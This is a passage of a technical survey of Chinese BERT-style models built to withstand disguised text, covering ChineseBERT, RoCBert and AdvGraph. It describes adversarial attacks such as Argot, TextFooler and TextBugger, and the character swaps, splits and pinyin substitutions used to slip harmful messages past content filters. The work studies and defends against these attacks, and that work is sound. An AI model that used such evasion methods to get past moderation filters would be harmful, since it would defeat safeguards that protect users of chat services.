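TextShield combined meaning, shape and sound in small networks, each built for a single filter. ChineseBERT, from 2021, puts the same three kinds of information into a pretrained model, which learns from billions of characters of general text before fine-tuning for a specific task. Its developers wanted the model to understand ordinary Chinese better and did not test it on altered text. Other researchers later did, and found that it usually held up slightly better than plain BERT, and much better in only a few tests.

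### Glyce and pictures of characters

*Glyce* (Meng, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of giving BERT pictures of characters. Meng and colleagues reasoned that a model could use the hints about meaning in a character's components. Earlier attempts had produced mixed results, and one had made a language model worse. Meng and colleagues blamed the simplified script, which has lost much of its pictorial content, and image networks designed for large photographs. There are also only about 10,000 characters to learn from.

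Glyce therefore uses eight scripts and writing styles, from ancient bronze inscriptions to modern print. Its small image network reduces each picture to a grid of two by two cells, like the squared paper on which beginners practise writing. During training the network also has to name the character in each picture. The total penalty is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{naming}},$$

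where $\lambda$ shrinks as training proceeds, so the naming exercise matters most at the start.

These choices suit ordinary text better than disguised text. 人 ("person") and 入 ("enter") look almost the same in modern print but have unrelated meanings. Meng and colleagues treated this resemblance as a source of confusion and pointed out that the two characters look very different in the bronze script. The naming exercise also trains the network to tell look-alikes apart, whereas a defence needs to use the resemblance as a clue that 入 may stand for 人.

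Glyce helped a little on ordinary text. Adding it to BERT raised accuracy on ChnSentiCorp, a collection of product and hotel reviews, from 95.4% to 95.9%. On the task of judging whether two questions have the same meaning, accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.7%.

### Three vectors become one

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), several of whom had also developed Glyce, added pronunciation in *ChineseBERT*. About 700 of the 7,000 common characters have more than one pronunciation, often with different meanings. For example, 乐 means "music" when pronounced *yuè* and "happy" when pronounced *lè*. Pinyin lets the model distinguish the two. The purpose was again to separate meanings, but pinyin can also connect different characters that sound alike.

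ChineseBERT gives every character three vectors, each with 768 numbers in the "base" version and 1,024 in the "large" one. The character vector comes from a table, as in BERT.

ChineseBERT computes each character's glyph vector from pictures of the character in three fonts: FangSong, a print style; XingKai, which resembles quick handwriting; and LiShu, based on an ancient script. Each picture is 24 by 24 pixels, so the three together have 24 × 24 × 3 = 1,728 brightness values. (The paper gives 2,352, which would fit pictures of 28 by 28.) ChineseBERT replaces Glyce's image network with a single layer that computes each number in the glyph vector as a weighted sum of all the pixels.

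For the pinyin vector, the program pypinyin first works out each character's pronunciation from context. The letters and a symbol for the tone go into eight slots, and dashes fill the rest. 猫 (*māo*, "cat") becomes m, a, o, 1 and four dashes. A small convolutional network then computes a list of values for each pair of neighbouring slots, such as "ma" or "ao". At each position in the list, it keeps only the largest value across all pairs. The resulting vector has the same length for every syllable.

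A fusion layer joins the character vector $C$, the glyph vector $G$ and the pinyin vector $P$ end to end, and reduces them to the length of one:

$$F = W_F\,[C;\,G;\,P].$$

In the base version, $W_F$ turns 2,304 numbers into 768. The model adds a vector for the character's position in the text and passes the result through 12 BERT-style layers (24 in the large version), which relate each character to those around it.

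### Training and results on ordinary text

Sun and colleagues trained the model from scratch because its structure kept them from starting with an existing BERT. They used web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, and kept about a tenth of the material, or 4 billion characters.

Like BERT, ChineseBERT is trained to guess hidden text. The training procedure selects 15% of the text, then replaces 80% of the selection with a blank marker and 10% with random characters or words, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. It selects whole words 90% of the time and single characters the other 10%. Single characters can be too easy to guess. For example, if only the last character of 紫禁城 ("Forbidden City") is missing, the model can infer it from the first two.

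These are some of the base version's results on unaltered text. RoBERTa is a BERT variant that had trained on more text.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | ChineseBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reading comprehension (CMRC), exact answers | 71.60 | 75.20 | 75.35 |
| Legal reading comprehension (CJRC), exact answers | 60.2 | 63.8 | 66.2 |
| Inference between two sentences (XNLI), accuracy | 78.2 | 78.8 | 79.6 |
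| Sentiment of reviews (ChnSentiCorp), accuracy | 95.4 | 95.6 | 95.7 |
| Topics of short news texts (TNEWS), accuracy | 56.58 | 56.94 | 58.95 |
| Finding names in text (OntoNotes), F1 | 80.87 | 80.37 | 81.65 |

ChineseBERT leads on all six, by 0.1 to 2.4 points over the better of the other two. To measure how much the extra vectors contributed, Sun and colleagues trained versions without them on the same data for the same number of steps. They compared these versions on only one task, OntoNotes, where F1 fell from 81.65 to 80.13 without glyphs, 80.48 without pinyin, and 79.76 without either.

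A later comparison by Wu and Yan suggests a smaller benefit. They retested the published models under identical conditions on six tasks from CLUE, a standard set of Chinese tests. ChineseBERT averaged 70.85 and BERT 68.34, but MacBERT, a variant that uses neither shape nor sound, reached 70.53. They also estimated that ChineseBERT's extra vectors add about 45 million parameters to BERT's roughly 110 million, and found that it trained about 30% more slowly.

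### A homophone and a look-alike

Two earlier examples show what the extra vectors can contribute. In one, 部 ("department") replaces 不 ("not") in 不好 ("not good"). In the other, 此 ("this") replaces 比 in 科比, Kobe Bryant's name.

| Vector | 不 (*bù*) and 部 (*bù*) | 比 (*bǐ*) and 此 (*cǐ*) |
|---|---|---|
| Character | No built-in closeness | No built-in closeness |
| Glyph | Far apart, since the pictures have little in common | Close, since the right halves are nearly the same |
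| Pinyin | Identical | Partly alike, since both syllables end in *i* with the third tone |

The fusion layer carries these differences forward. If $a$ is the original character and $b$ its replacement, and $W_C$, $W_G$ and $W_P$ are the parts of $W_F$ that apply to the three vectors, then

$$F_b - F_a = W_C(C_b - C_a) + W_G(G_b - G_a) + W_P(P_b - P_a).$$

For 不 and 部 the last term is zero, but the other two remain. For 比 and 此 the middle term is small, but the character vectors still differ. Each pair's fused vectors are therefore closer together than its vectors in BERT only if training gives the matching part enough weight.

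The glyph vector also depends on a component's position, because the layer weights each pixel separately. For example, 课 and 裸 share many pixels because both have 果 on the right. In 裹 ("wrap"), the same component is squeezed into the middle, where it covers different pixels.

Even when two vectors are close, the model still has to learn what that means. In 部好, all three vectors correctly describe 部, so nothing in the input marks the character as wrong. The model has to detect that "department" does not fit, identify which other character pronounced *bù* would, and give that possibility more weight than the literal meaning. The fusion layer cannot do this because it applies the same $W_F$ in every sentence, so the later layers have to. Su and colleagues, who developed RoCBert, criticised the design because it cannot favour whichever of the three vectors is useful in a given context.

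Pretraining does little to make ChineseBERT use shape and pinyin to interpret wrong characters. In correctly written text, a character determines its picture and, for most characters, its pronunciation, so the model can do well by relying mainly on the character vector. Apart from typing errors in the web pages, the only wrong characters in the training text are random replacements. Pretraining selects 15% of the characters for prediction and replaces 10% of those, or 1.5% of the text, with random characters, which rarely look or sound like the originals. The model probably learns to disregard a character that does not fit, when it should use the character's sound and shape as clues.

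A substitution can even make the pinyin of a neighbouring character wrong. In 音乐 (*yīnyuè*, "music"), pypinyin uses the whole word to assign 乐 the reading *yuè*. If 因, also pronounced *yīn*, replaces 音, the two characters no longer form that word, and pypinyin may assign 乐 the reading *lè* instead.

### Scores under attack

Su and colleagues fine-tuned several models on unaltered text, then tested them against Argot's character changes and TextFooler's synonyms, altering at most 20% of each text. Each cell in the table shows BERT's accuracy, then ChineseBERT's.

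| Task | Unaltered text | Argot | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp (sentiment) | 91.16 / 91.01 | 46.65 / 47.78 | 62.29 / 65.73 |
| TNEWS (news topics) | 56.84 / 57.65 | 40.18 / 50.27 | 42.05 / 51.01 |
| AFQMC (matching questions) | 74.07 / 73.77 | 51.24 / 52.41 | 57.69 / 57.92 |
| CSL (keywords of abstracts) | 81.83 / 81.77 | 52.40 / 53.79 | 61.06 / 61.27 |
| CMNLI (inference) | 80.53 / 81.42 | 45.52 / 47.15 | 50.21 / 52.85 |

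On four of the five tasks, ChineseBERT's advantage under Argot was less than two points. On sentiment, its accuracy fell below the 50% expected by chance. Of the reviews each model had classified correctly, Argot's attack succeeded on about 49% for BERT and 48% for ChineseBERT. The gap was much wider on news topics, where the attack success rates were about 29% for BERT and 13% for ChineseBERT.

Su and colleagues attribute ChineseBERT's better scores to its shape and sound vectors. That doesn't fully explain the result on TNEWS, where the model is also nine points ahead under TextFooler. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, which normally don't look or sound like the originals, so the extra vectors should be of little use. Part of the advantage on TNEWS probably has another cause, perhaps a difference in pretraining.

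Su and colleagues also collected harmful messages from an online chat service and trained the models on a mixture of these and normal messages. The people who wrote the harmful messages had disguised about 90% of them. ChineseBERT classified 85.52% of the test messages correctly, and BERT classified 85.11% correctly. The test set had about 400 messages, so the difference was one or two messages.

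*RoChBert* includes a second independent test. It is a more direct one, because its look-alike and sound-alike replacements are exactly the changes that the extra vectors should help with. These are the success rates of the TextBugger search when it could alter at most 20% of a text, so lower is better:

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | ChineseBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp (sentiment) | 69.26% | 54.19% | 42.67% |
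| DMSC (film reviews) | 60.19% | 53.90% | 59.37% |
| THUCNews (news topics) | 43.21% | 30.27% | 36.23% |
| OCNLI (inference) | 35.95% | 37.09% | 35.27% |

ChineseBERT does better than BERT on all four tasks, though by less than a point on two of them. RoBERTa, which has no information about shape or sound, beats ChineseBERT on film reviews and news. More or better pretraining on ordinary text can therefore protect a model as much as the extra vectors do. When there was no limit on how much the search could alter, it misled ChineseBERT on 92.20% of the film reviews and BERT on only 78.75%. *RoChBert* calls ChineseBERT's improvement over ordinary models "very limited".

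The two teams got very different results on ChnSentiCorp. Su and colleagues fine-tuned on about 2,000 reviews, while *RoChBert* used 9,600. The larger training set may have given ChineseBERT more chance to learn to use its extra vectors. Argot can also split characters, and the extra vectors help little against that. When 科 (*kē*) becomes 禾斗, the model receives two characters, each with its own picture, pronounced *hé* and *dǒu*, neither of which resembles *kē*.

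### Whether the model uses the clues

In *Investigating Glyph-Phonetic Information for Chinese Spell Checking*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tested whether the input vectors of BERT and ChineseBERT contain information about characters' shape and pronunciation. They trained a small classifier to tell from two characters' vectors whether one character is part of the other, as 尔 is part of 称. It was right 75.5% of the time with ChineseBERT's vectors and 75.2% with BERT's, so the character images ChineseBERT uses added almost nothing on this measure. A similar classifier for matching pronunciations did little better than guessing with BERT's vectors and clearly better with ChineseBERT's.

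ChineseBERT still contains some shape information. In the layout test by Wu and Yan, a fine-tuned ChineseBERT scored 66.2 on characters outside its vocabulary, compared with 12.4 for BERT. Training can teach the model to use this information if the task requires it. Pronunciation may still be easier to use. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis Study for Chinese Spelling Check* (2023) found that spelling correctors with sound information generally did better than those with shape information, perhaps because pinyin is a simple sequence of letters that a network can encode directly.

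Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the models use a wrong character as a clue. One of their sentences means "I'm going to the south of the city to see my grandmother", but has 贝 ("shell") where 见 ("see") should be. If the position is blank, "pick up" fits as well as "see", but 贝 suggests "see" because it looks like 见. They took the cases in which a model ranked an incorrect character highest for the blank, gave it the misspelled character, and counted how often it then ranked the correct one higher.

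Random guessing would have achieved this in 15.61% of cases. Before any training in spelling correction, BERT did so in 34.57% of cases and ChineseBERT in 31.17%. After training on errors that shared no wrong-and-right pairs with the test, the figures were 41.67% and 40.32%, and the two models corrected spelling almost equally well, with F1 scores of 33.32 and 33.23. ChineseBERT's extra information about each character gave it no advantage on unfamiliar errors.

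ChineseBERT did outperform BERT when the training data contained 799 of the 824 pairs in the test. It used the clue in 96.83% of cases, compared with 92.10% for BERT, and its F1 score for correction was 74.59, compared with 72.71. PLOME, a model whose pretraining replaces characters with similar ones, used the clue in 80.83% of cases even after fine-tuning without the test pairs. But its F1 score for correction was only 39.70, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it had memorised particular pairs during pretraining.

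## Pretraining on altered text: RoCBert, 2022

Like ChineseBERT, RoCBert takes the shape and sound of each character as input, but it is also pretrained on disguised text. Su and colleagues at WeChat AI, a research group at the Chinese messaging service WeChat, published it in 2022. A program alters sentences in the ways people disguise them, and the model learns to give each altered sentence nearly the same vector as its original.

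Some earlier evidence suggested that extra input does little by itself. Zhang and colleagues, who built Argot in 2020, also tried two simple defences against it. Adding pinyin vectors to the classifiers lowered the average attack success rate from 70.1% to 65.4%. Adding glyph vectors lowered it from 80.1% to 77.7%, even though Argot could use only look-alike characters in that test.

The released model comes with the example ba黎系＿国的首都, in which the model has to fill the blank. The unaltered sentence is 巴黎是法国的首都, "Paris is the capital of France". The Latin letters "ba" replace 巴, the first character of "Paris", and 系 (*xì*) replaces 是 (*shì*, "is"). A reader of Chinese will still fill in 法, the first character of "France", and RoCBert's training should let the model do the same.

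### How the program alters a sentence

The program has nine operations, which include substituting homophones, similar-looking characters or synonyms, as well as splitting characters, shuffling them and converting them to pinyin. For each sentence, it selects how many characters to alter, which ones, and how many operations to apply to each.

To pretrain RoCBert, Su and colleagues altered about 15% of the characters in the text, with some random variation from sentence to sentence. They altered characters from informative words more often than characters from other words. They tested these choices by pretraining versions with different settings. Of the ratios they tried, from 5% to 25%, 15% worked best. Using a fixed ratio for every sentence was consistently worse, and choosing characters without regard to their importance was much worse.

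Operations can follow one another on the same character. The probability that a character undergoes exactly $k$ operations is

$$P(k) = 0.7 \times 0.3^{\,k-1}.$$

In a sentence of 40 characters, the program therefore alters about 40 × 0.15 = 6. Each of the six has a 70% chance of undergoing one operation, a 21% chance of two and a 6.3% chance of three, with an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The chance that all six undergo only one operation is $0.7^6$, or about 12%, so most sentences of this length contain at least one character altered more than once, such as one converted to pinyin in which a digit then replaces a letter.

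Combining several alterations is risky because the training treats the altered sentence as equivalent to the original, even when it contains characters that a reader presumably could not recover after three operations. Such cases are rare because long chains of operations are unlikely.

### Where shape and sound enter the model

RoCBert represents a character's sound by adding up a learned vector for each letter of its pinyin. This ignores the order of the letters, so *guo* and *gou* have the same sum. Su and colleagues argue that little is lost because Mandarin has only about 400 syllables without tones, and the letters usually identify the syllable whatever their order. A convolutional network that takes order into account, similar to ChineseBERT's, did worse in their tests.

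To represent a character's shape, the model uses a 32-by-32-pixel picture of it, which an image network turns into a vector. Su and colleagues trained this network beforehand and kept it frozen during the main pretraining.

RoCBert adds shape and sound later than ChineseBERT does, and only once, at layer 1 of the base model and layer 3 of the large one. By then each character's vector already contains some information about its neighbours. The model can use this context to weight meaning, shape and sound, so in principle it can rely on sound where a character makes no sense and on meaning where the character fits.

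The layer where the features were added made little difference. In a small trial on news topics, accuracy under Argot was 44.59% with the best choice, 44.27% with the features at the input, 44.33% at layer 4 and 43.56% at layer 10. Only layer 10 was clearly worse, by about one point.

The released version of RoCBert has a simpler design than the one in the paper. According to the documentation from Su and colleagues, its default setting joins a character vector of 768 numbers, a shape vector of 512 and a sound vector of 768 at the input, and one layer then reduces the 2,048 numbers to 768. This is essentially ChineseBERT's fusion layer. The released version also looks up each pronunciation in a table of 910 entries rather than adding up letters. Tests of the released model therefore evaluate a slightly different system from the paper's, though joining the vectors at the input lowered the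 score by less than a point in the small trial.

### Matching altered sentences to their originals

RoCBert's main addition is contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. Here, the matching texts are a sentence and its altered version. For a batch of $N$ sentences, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(h_i,\tilde h_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\text{sim}(h_i,\tilde h_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

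The vector $h_i$ represents the $i$-th original sentence as a whole, and $\tilde h_i$ represents the altered version of that sentence. The function sim measures how similar two vectors are. The sum in the denominator runs over the altered versions of all the sentences in the batch, so the fraction is the probability of picking the one that matches the $i$-th original. The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, determines how much small differences in similarity affect this probability.

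MindNLP's *roc_bert*, a port of the released code to another software library, multiplies the similarities by 100, which corresponds to $\tau = 0.01$. Suppose a batch has only two sentences, and the first has a similarity of 0.90 to its own altered version and 0.85 to the second sentence's altered version. Multiplying by 100 turns the difference of 0.05 into 5, so the probability of the right match is $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or about 99.3%, and the penalty is about 0.007. If the two similarities were swapped, the penalty would be about 5.

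The code averages two such comparisons, one starting from the full original and the other from the masked input used for word prediction. MindNLP appears to have a bug here. The code multiplies the lengths of the two vectors and ignores their directions, so it does not measure whether they are similar. This would affect anyone who used the port for further pretraining.

All the candidates in the denominator are altered, so the model cannot find the right one just by noticing strange characters. But the task may still be too easy. The example settings that Su and colleagues published with their code use batches of 384 sentences. If a sentence has 40 characters and the program alters six, the other 34 will often be enough to tell it from the other 383 sentences. The model could then learn to ignore wrong characters without learning what they stand for. This may be why altering informative words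 helps, since the remaining characters are then less useful for identifying the sentence.

RoCBert also learns to predict masked words, as BERT does, and the total penalty is the sum of the two:

$$L = L_{\text{con}} + L_{\text{mask}}.$$

Predicting masked words teaches the model how words are used in context. The contrastive objective trains the vector for the whole sentence, which a classifier later uses.

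### Results on altered text

Su and colleagues fine-tuned RoCBert and several other pretrained models on unaltered text for the same five tasks they used to test ChineseBERT. The table compares the base models. ChineseBERT came second on every task under the Argot attack. The success rates are calculated from each model's accuracy before and after the attack.

| Task | RoCBert, unaltered | RoCBert, Argot | ChineseBERT, Argot | Attack success, RoCBert | Attack success, ChineseBERT |
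|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp (sentiment) | 91.45 | 68.40 | 47.78 | 25% | 48% |
| TNEWS (news topics) | 58.64 | 52.21 | 50.27 | 11% | 13% |
| AFQMC (matching questions) | 75.48 | 62.16 | 52.41 | 18% | 29% |
| CSL (keywords of abstracts) | 83.83 | 63.07 | 53.79 | 25% | 34% |
| CMNLI (inference) | 81.27 | 55.17 | 47.15 | 32% | 42% |

The largest improvement is on sentiment, where RoCBert is more than 20 points ahead and still classifies more than two thirds of the reviews correctly. It leads by eight to ten points on three other tasks, but by only about two on TNEWS, where ChineseBERT also did unusually well. Zhang and colleagues found that Argot succeeds more often on longer texts because it has more places to make changes, so the shortness of the news titles in TNEWS may partly explain why both models do so well on this task.

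RoCBert's accuracy on unaltered text did not suffer overall. It had the best score in four of the five tasks. The exception was CMNLI, where it scored 81.27, behind ChineseBERT at 81.42 and Ernie-gram at 82.22. Ernie-gram is a Baidu model that uses neither the shape nor the sound of characters. The large versions of RoCBert and Ernie-gram were nearly level on this task, at 82.38 and 82.36.

Increasing model size alone gave little protection. On the four tasks other than sentiment, the large RoCBert scored only 1.5 to 3.3 points higher under Argot than the base version. The large Ernie-gram scored 50.64 on question matching, almost the same as its base version's 50.34 and far below the base RoCBert.

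### How new the attacks were

The fine-tuning used only unaltered text, which fits Su and colleagues' description of these results as a test of how well the models cope with unknown attacks. The description fits RoCBert's pretraining much less well, because that included altered text.

One of the paper's three tests, ADV, uses the same program that produced RoCBert's pretraining text. It therefore shows whether the model learned to handle the kinds of alteration it was trained on, and is no evidence about unfamiliar ones. ADV is also fairly mild. It lowered BERT's accuracy at matching questions from 74.07 to 72.04, while Argot lowered it to 51.24. Under ADV, RoCBert scored only 1.4 to 3.0 points higher than the best other base model on the four tasks other than sentiment.

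Argot is a better test because it was developed separately and looks for alterations by querying the model. RoCBert's defence is part of the model, so querying the model also queries the defence. If Su and colleagues ran the search separately against each model, as is usual, this was an adaptive attack. But Argot's five kinds of change all have counterparts among RoCBert's nine operations, so the search finds new combinations of kinds of change that the model has already trained on.

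TextFooler, the third test, uses only synonyms, which RoCBert's program also includes. RoCBert led by 1.0 point on news topics and by 5.0 to 7.1 points on question matching, keywords and inference. Shape and sound should help little against synonyms, so most of this improvement probably comes from the training.

A stronger test would have left one operation, such as splitting, out of pretraining and then measured how well the model handled it. Without such a test, the results support only the conclusion that pretraining on a broad set of alterations protects a model against a search that uses the same kinds of alteration.

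### Messages that people had disguised

The chat messages that Su and colleagues used to test both RoCBert and ChineseBERT are closer to real use because people wrote the disguises themselves. RoCBert classified 87.10% of the test messages correctly, and Ernie-gram, the next best base model, classified 85.94%. The difference is about five messages and could easily be due to chance.

Su and colleagues attribute the small gap to fine-tuning, which gave every model a chance to learn the disguises from labelled examples. Ordinary models learned them fairly well, and the large Ernie-gram scored 87.30%, slightly more than the base RoCBert. Pretraining on altered text therefore seems most useful when a filter's developers have no disguised examples to train on, and much less useful once they have a few thousand.

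Xiong, Qing and colleagues (2024) tested RoCBert again in *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration*, as a starting point for their own defence. On a similar collection of disguised messages, RoCBert had an F1 score of 85.94 and MacBERT 84.74, again a lead of about one point. RoCBert caught 95.8% of the harmful messages, and MacBERT caught 93.4%.

Both models achieved this while also flagging many normal messages as harmful. About 22% of the messages each model flagged were normal. Because the collection had equal numbers of harmful and normal messages, these figures imply that each model flagged about 27% of the normal ones. In a real chat service, where nearly all messages are normal, most flagged messages would then be normal too.

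Xiong and colleagues also repeated the Argot tests on two tasks, and their results differ sharply from the original ones:

| Task and model | Su and colleagues (accuracy) | Xiong and colleagues (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| AFQMC, MacBERT | 50.78 | 61.50 |
| AFQMC, RoCBert | 62.16 | 62.07 |
| TNEWS, MacBERT | 41.94 | 51.54 |
| TNEWS, RoCBert | 52.21 | 51.83 |

RoCBert's scores are almost the same in both papers, but MacBERT's are about ten points higher in the second, which reduces RoCBert's lead from more than ten points to less than one. The papers use different measures, but that is unlikely to explain a change of this size in only one model.

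The later tests probably used a weaker attack. On question matching, Argot lowered RoCBert's score by 13 points in the original tests and by 8 in the later ones. Xiong and colleagues say they used Argot to alter the data, and they may have altered each text once and given every model the same version. That would miss many alterations that a search directed at MacBERT would have found. They may also have used the released RoCBert, which has a simpler fusion. Neither explanation is certain, and only the original team's tests support the large leads in the original paper.

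Xiong and colleagues also question whether RoCBert's robustness lasts through fine-tuning. Pretraining teaches the model to match altered sentences with their originals, but fine-tuning on unaltered text does nothing to maintain this. The original results show that a good deal of the protection survives, at least on sentiment, but not how much was lost, because accuracy on these tasks can only be measured after fine-tuning.

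### Which parts of RoCBert mattered

Su and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time. To save computation, they pretrained each version for only one pass over a million texts and tested it on TNEWS. The last column gives the attack success rate, calculated from the two accuracies.

| Version | Unaltered | Under Argot | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting | 55.38 | 44.59 | 19.5% |
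| Without sound | 54.71 | 42.08 | 23.1% |
| Without shape | 53.35 | 41.86 | 21.5% |
| With shape, but no advance training of the image network | 53.29 | 40.08 | 24.8% |
| Contrastive learning only | 54.97 | 39.25 | 28.6% |
| Latin letters and pinyin grouped into fragments | 55.40 | 35.67 | 35.6% |
| Masked-word prediction only | 54.63 | 33.75 | 38.2% |

Leaving out contrastive learning lowers the score most. The version trained only to predict masked words scores 10.8 points lower under Argot than the best setting, even though it still has both shape and sound vectors. Removing shape lowers the score by 2.7 points, and removing sound lowers it by 2.5. In this small run, the training objective mattered much more than either feature, which is consistent with ChineseBERT's small gains on most tasks.

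The comparison does not isolate the effect of contrastive learning. Su and colleagues describe the masked-word version as standard BERT training, so removing the contrastive part also removed the altered text. They separately tested contrastive learning on unaltered text using SimCSE, which passes the same sentence through the model twice while randomly switching off parts of the network, then treats the two results as a matching pair. This rarely helped against the attacks, so contrastive learning needs realistic alterations to be useful here. A model trained to predict the original words from altered text, without contrastive learning, might have done just as well, but they did not test one.

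Removing masked-word prediction also lowers accuracy under Argot, by 5.3 points, but hardly changes accuracy on unaltered text. This may be because a model trained only to match whole sentences doesn't learn enough about individual words to interpret altered ones.

The second largest loss came from grouping Latin letters into fragments. Many tokenizers do this with frequent letter sequences, and Su and colleagues tried it for pinyin and other non-Chinese text, using a vocabulary of 20,000 fragments learned from unaltered text. Accuracy under Argot fell by 8.9 points, more than three times the effect of removing shape or sound. They suggest that a single changed letter breaks up a familiar fragment. If *kebi* becomes *keb1*, for example, a tokenizer may divide it in a different place, whereas a model that processes letters one by one still receives *k*, *e* and *b*. Accuracy on unaltered text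 was nearly the same with both methods, so testing only on ordinary text would not have revealed the problem.

Su and colleagues conclude that shape matters more than sound, but the raw scores under the Argot attack support this only weakly: 41.86 without shape and 42.08 without sound. Removing shape also lowers accuracy on unaltered text by two points, which accounts for most of its effect. Relative to each version's accuracy before the attack, the attack succeeds slightly more often when sound is removed, which supports the opposite conclusion. With only one reported score per setting, the differences are too small to settle the question.

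Shape vectors helped only when the image network was trained beforehand. Without that training, they were worse than no shape vectors at all. A similar training stage for sound brought no gain, and accuracy under Argot was 43.56. The model can probably learn to use pinyin letters during ordinary pretraining because they form a small, regular set, whereas pictures of thousands of characters are harder to interpret from scratch.

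These figures probably understate the combined role of shape and sound. Many characters resemble each other in both, so one feature can partly make up for the loss of the other. Su and colleagues do not report a version with both removed. TNEWS is also the task where the finished model had its smallest lead over ChineseBERT, so the same changes might have had larger effects on sentiment or inference tasks.

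### Spelling correction and adversarial training instead

Pretraining a model from scratch takes a lot of computation, and two other methods can protect an existing model with less. For each task, Su and colleagues tried both methods on the model, other than RoCBert, that had done best on unaltered text. This was ChineseBERT for news topics, MacBERT for sentiment and Ernie-gram for the other three tasks.

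The first was to run a spelling corrector, SpellGCN (2020), before the model. SpellGCN includes information about which characters look or sound alike. It improved accuracy under attack only marginally, and it made the results worse on inference with ADV. Su and colleagues suggest that these kinds of errors were new to the corrector and that its own mistakes carried over to the classifier. Pycorrector had similar trouble in the tests of TextShield, so information about similar characters is not enough to make a general corrector suitable for disguised text.

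The second was adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the fine-tuning data. This helped a great deal. RoCBert, fine-tuned without such examples, did about as well as the other models did with them, and better on some tasks. The adversarially trained models had an advantage in this comparison, because their altered examples came from the same program that was later used to attack them. RoCBert also had an advantage, because its pretraining included the same kinds of change.

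Adversarial training also requires a new set of altered examples for every task, and a search such as Argot has to query the model many times to produce them. RoCBert's developers had to pretrain it on altered text only once, and anyone can then fine-tune it on ordinary labelled text. When Su and colleagues added adversarial training to RoCBert, it became even more robust, so task-specific examples were still useful after pretraining on altered text.

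## Adding a similarity graph during fine-tuning, 2021 to 2024

ChineseBERT and RoCBert each needed their own pretraining run, which takes a lot of computing power, and anyone already running a filter on another model would have to replace that model. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities tried an approach that needed less computing power. They worked out once which characters resemble each other, stored the result in a similarity graph like StoneSkipping's, and connected the graph to an existing model. AdvGraph did this for small classifiers, and RoChBert and CHANGE did it for BERT-style models. The graph helped in all three systems, but it helped the BERT-style models much more when they also trained on altered text.

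### How AdvGraph finds similar characters

Li and colleagues, several of whom had built TextShield, introduced AdvGraph in 2021. Its graph links two characters if their pinyin is identical, or if removing one letter from one pinyin spelling gives the other. This rule connects *shan* with *san* and *ying* with *yin*, which speakers with some regional accents confuse. It also connects *bao* with *ba*, which few listeners would confuse. It misses *nan* and *lan*, another common dialect confusion, because turning one into the other requires replacing a letter, not removing one.

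Shape is harder to compare, and TextShield had left this to chance, since its image network never learned which characters look alike. For AdvGraph, people labelled 10,000 triplets drawn from 3,000 common characters. Each triplet has a character $x_i$, a similar one $x_i^+$ and a dissimilar one $x_i^-$, such as 比, 此 and 国. An image network turns a 24-by-24-pixel picture of each character into a vector $h(x)$, and training minimises the triplet loss

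$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\Big[\lVert h(x_i)-h(x_i^+)\rVert^2-\lVert h(x_i)-h(x_i^-)\rVert^2+\alpha\Big]_+ .$$

The double bars denote the distance between two vectors, and the plus sign means that negative values are replaced with zero. The penalty is therefore zero once the dissimilar character's squared distance exceeds the similar one's by at least the margin $\alpha$. With a margin of 1, squared distances of 0.5 for the similar character and 2.0 for the dissimilar one give 0.5 − 2.0 + 1 = −0.5, so the penalty is zero. If the dissimilar character's squared distance were 1.2, the penalty would be 0.3, and training would push that character away. After training, the program links every character to the ten whose vectors are closest.

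### From the graph to vectors

AdvGraph turns the graph into vectors with node2vec, a general method for networks that Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, applied to social and biological data. Like StoneSkipping, it takes random walks through the network and treats them as sentences. If $f(u)$ is the vector of character $u$, the probability of meeting character $n$ near it on a walk is

$$\Pr(n\mid f(u))=\frac{\exp(f(n)\cdot f(u))}{\sum_{v}\exp(f(v)\cdot f(u))},$$

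where the sum covers all characters in the graph. Training raises this probability for characters that do occur together on walks, which pulls their vectors towards each other.

What node2vec adds is control over where the walk goes. Suppose it has just moved from character $t$ to character $v$. As the survey *Network Representation Learning* (2021) explains, each possible next character $x$ gets a weight that depends on its distance from $t$:

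$$\alpha_{pq}(t,x)=\begin{cases}1/p & \text{if } x \text{ is } t \text{ itself}\\ 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is linked to } t\\ 1/q & \text{if } x \text{ is two links from } t.\end{cases}$$

Let $p=2$ and $q=0.5$, and let $v$ have four neighbours: $t$, one character linked to $t$, and two characters that are not linked to $t$. Their weights are 0.5, 1, 2 and 2, so the walk returns to $t$ with a probability of about 9%, moves to the character linked to $t$ with 18%, and moves to each of the other two with 36%. The walk therefore tends to move farther from its starting point when $q$ is small than when it is large. When $p$ and $q$ are both 1, it is an ordinary random walk.

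Grover and Leskovec found that walks that travel far tend to give similar vectors to nodes in the same cluster, while walks that stay close favour nodes with the same role, such as two hubs in different parts of the network. Li and colleagues wanted to capture both kinds of similarity. Clusters clearly help, because characters in a cluster can stand in for one another. It is less clear how a defence benefits from treating two characters as similar just because each has many variants of its own.

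The walks also capture second-order variants, which are replacements not directly linked to the original character. For example, spammers often write 崴 for 微 (*wēi*), the first character of WeChat's Chinese name, but the graph does not link the two directly. They are plausibly connected through 威, which sounds like 微 and forms the lower part of 崴. A walk through all three brings the vectors of 微 and 崴 closer together.

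AdvGraph then combines the graph vectors with ordinary skip-gram vectors by intermediate fusion, as TextShield does. The graph and its vectors do not depend on the task, so a new filter can use them unchanged.

### AdvGraph on real and searched-for disguises

Li and colleagues tested AdvGraph on spam advertisements from the shopping site Taobao and on film comments from Douban. For each task they also collected 1,000 texts that people had disguised. Each cell of this table gives the figure for the undefended classifier first, then the figure for the same classifier with AdvGraph.

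| Classifier and task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on real disguised texts | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
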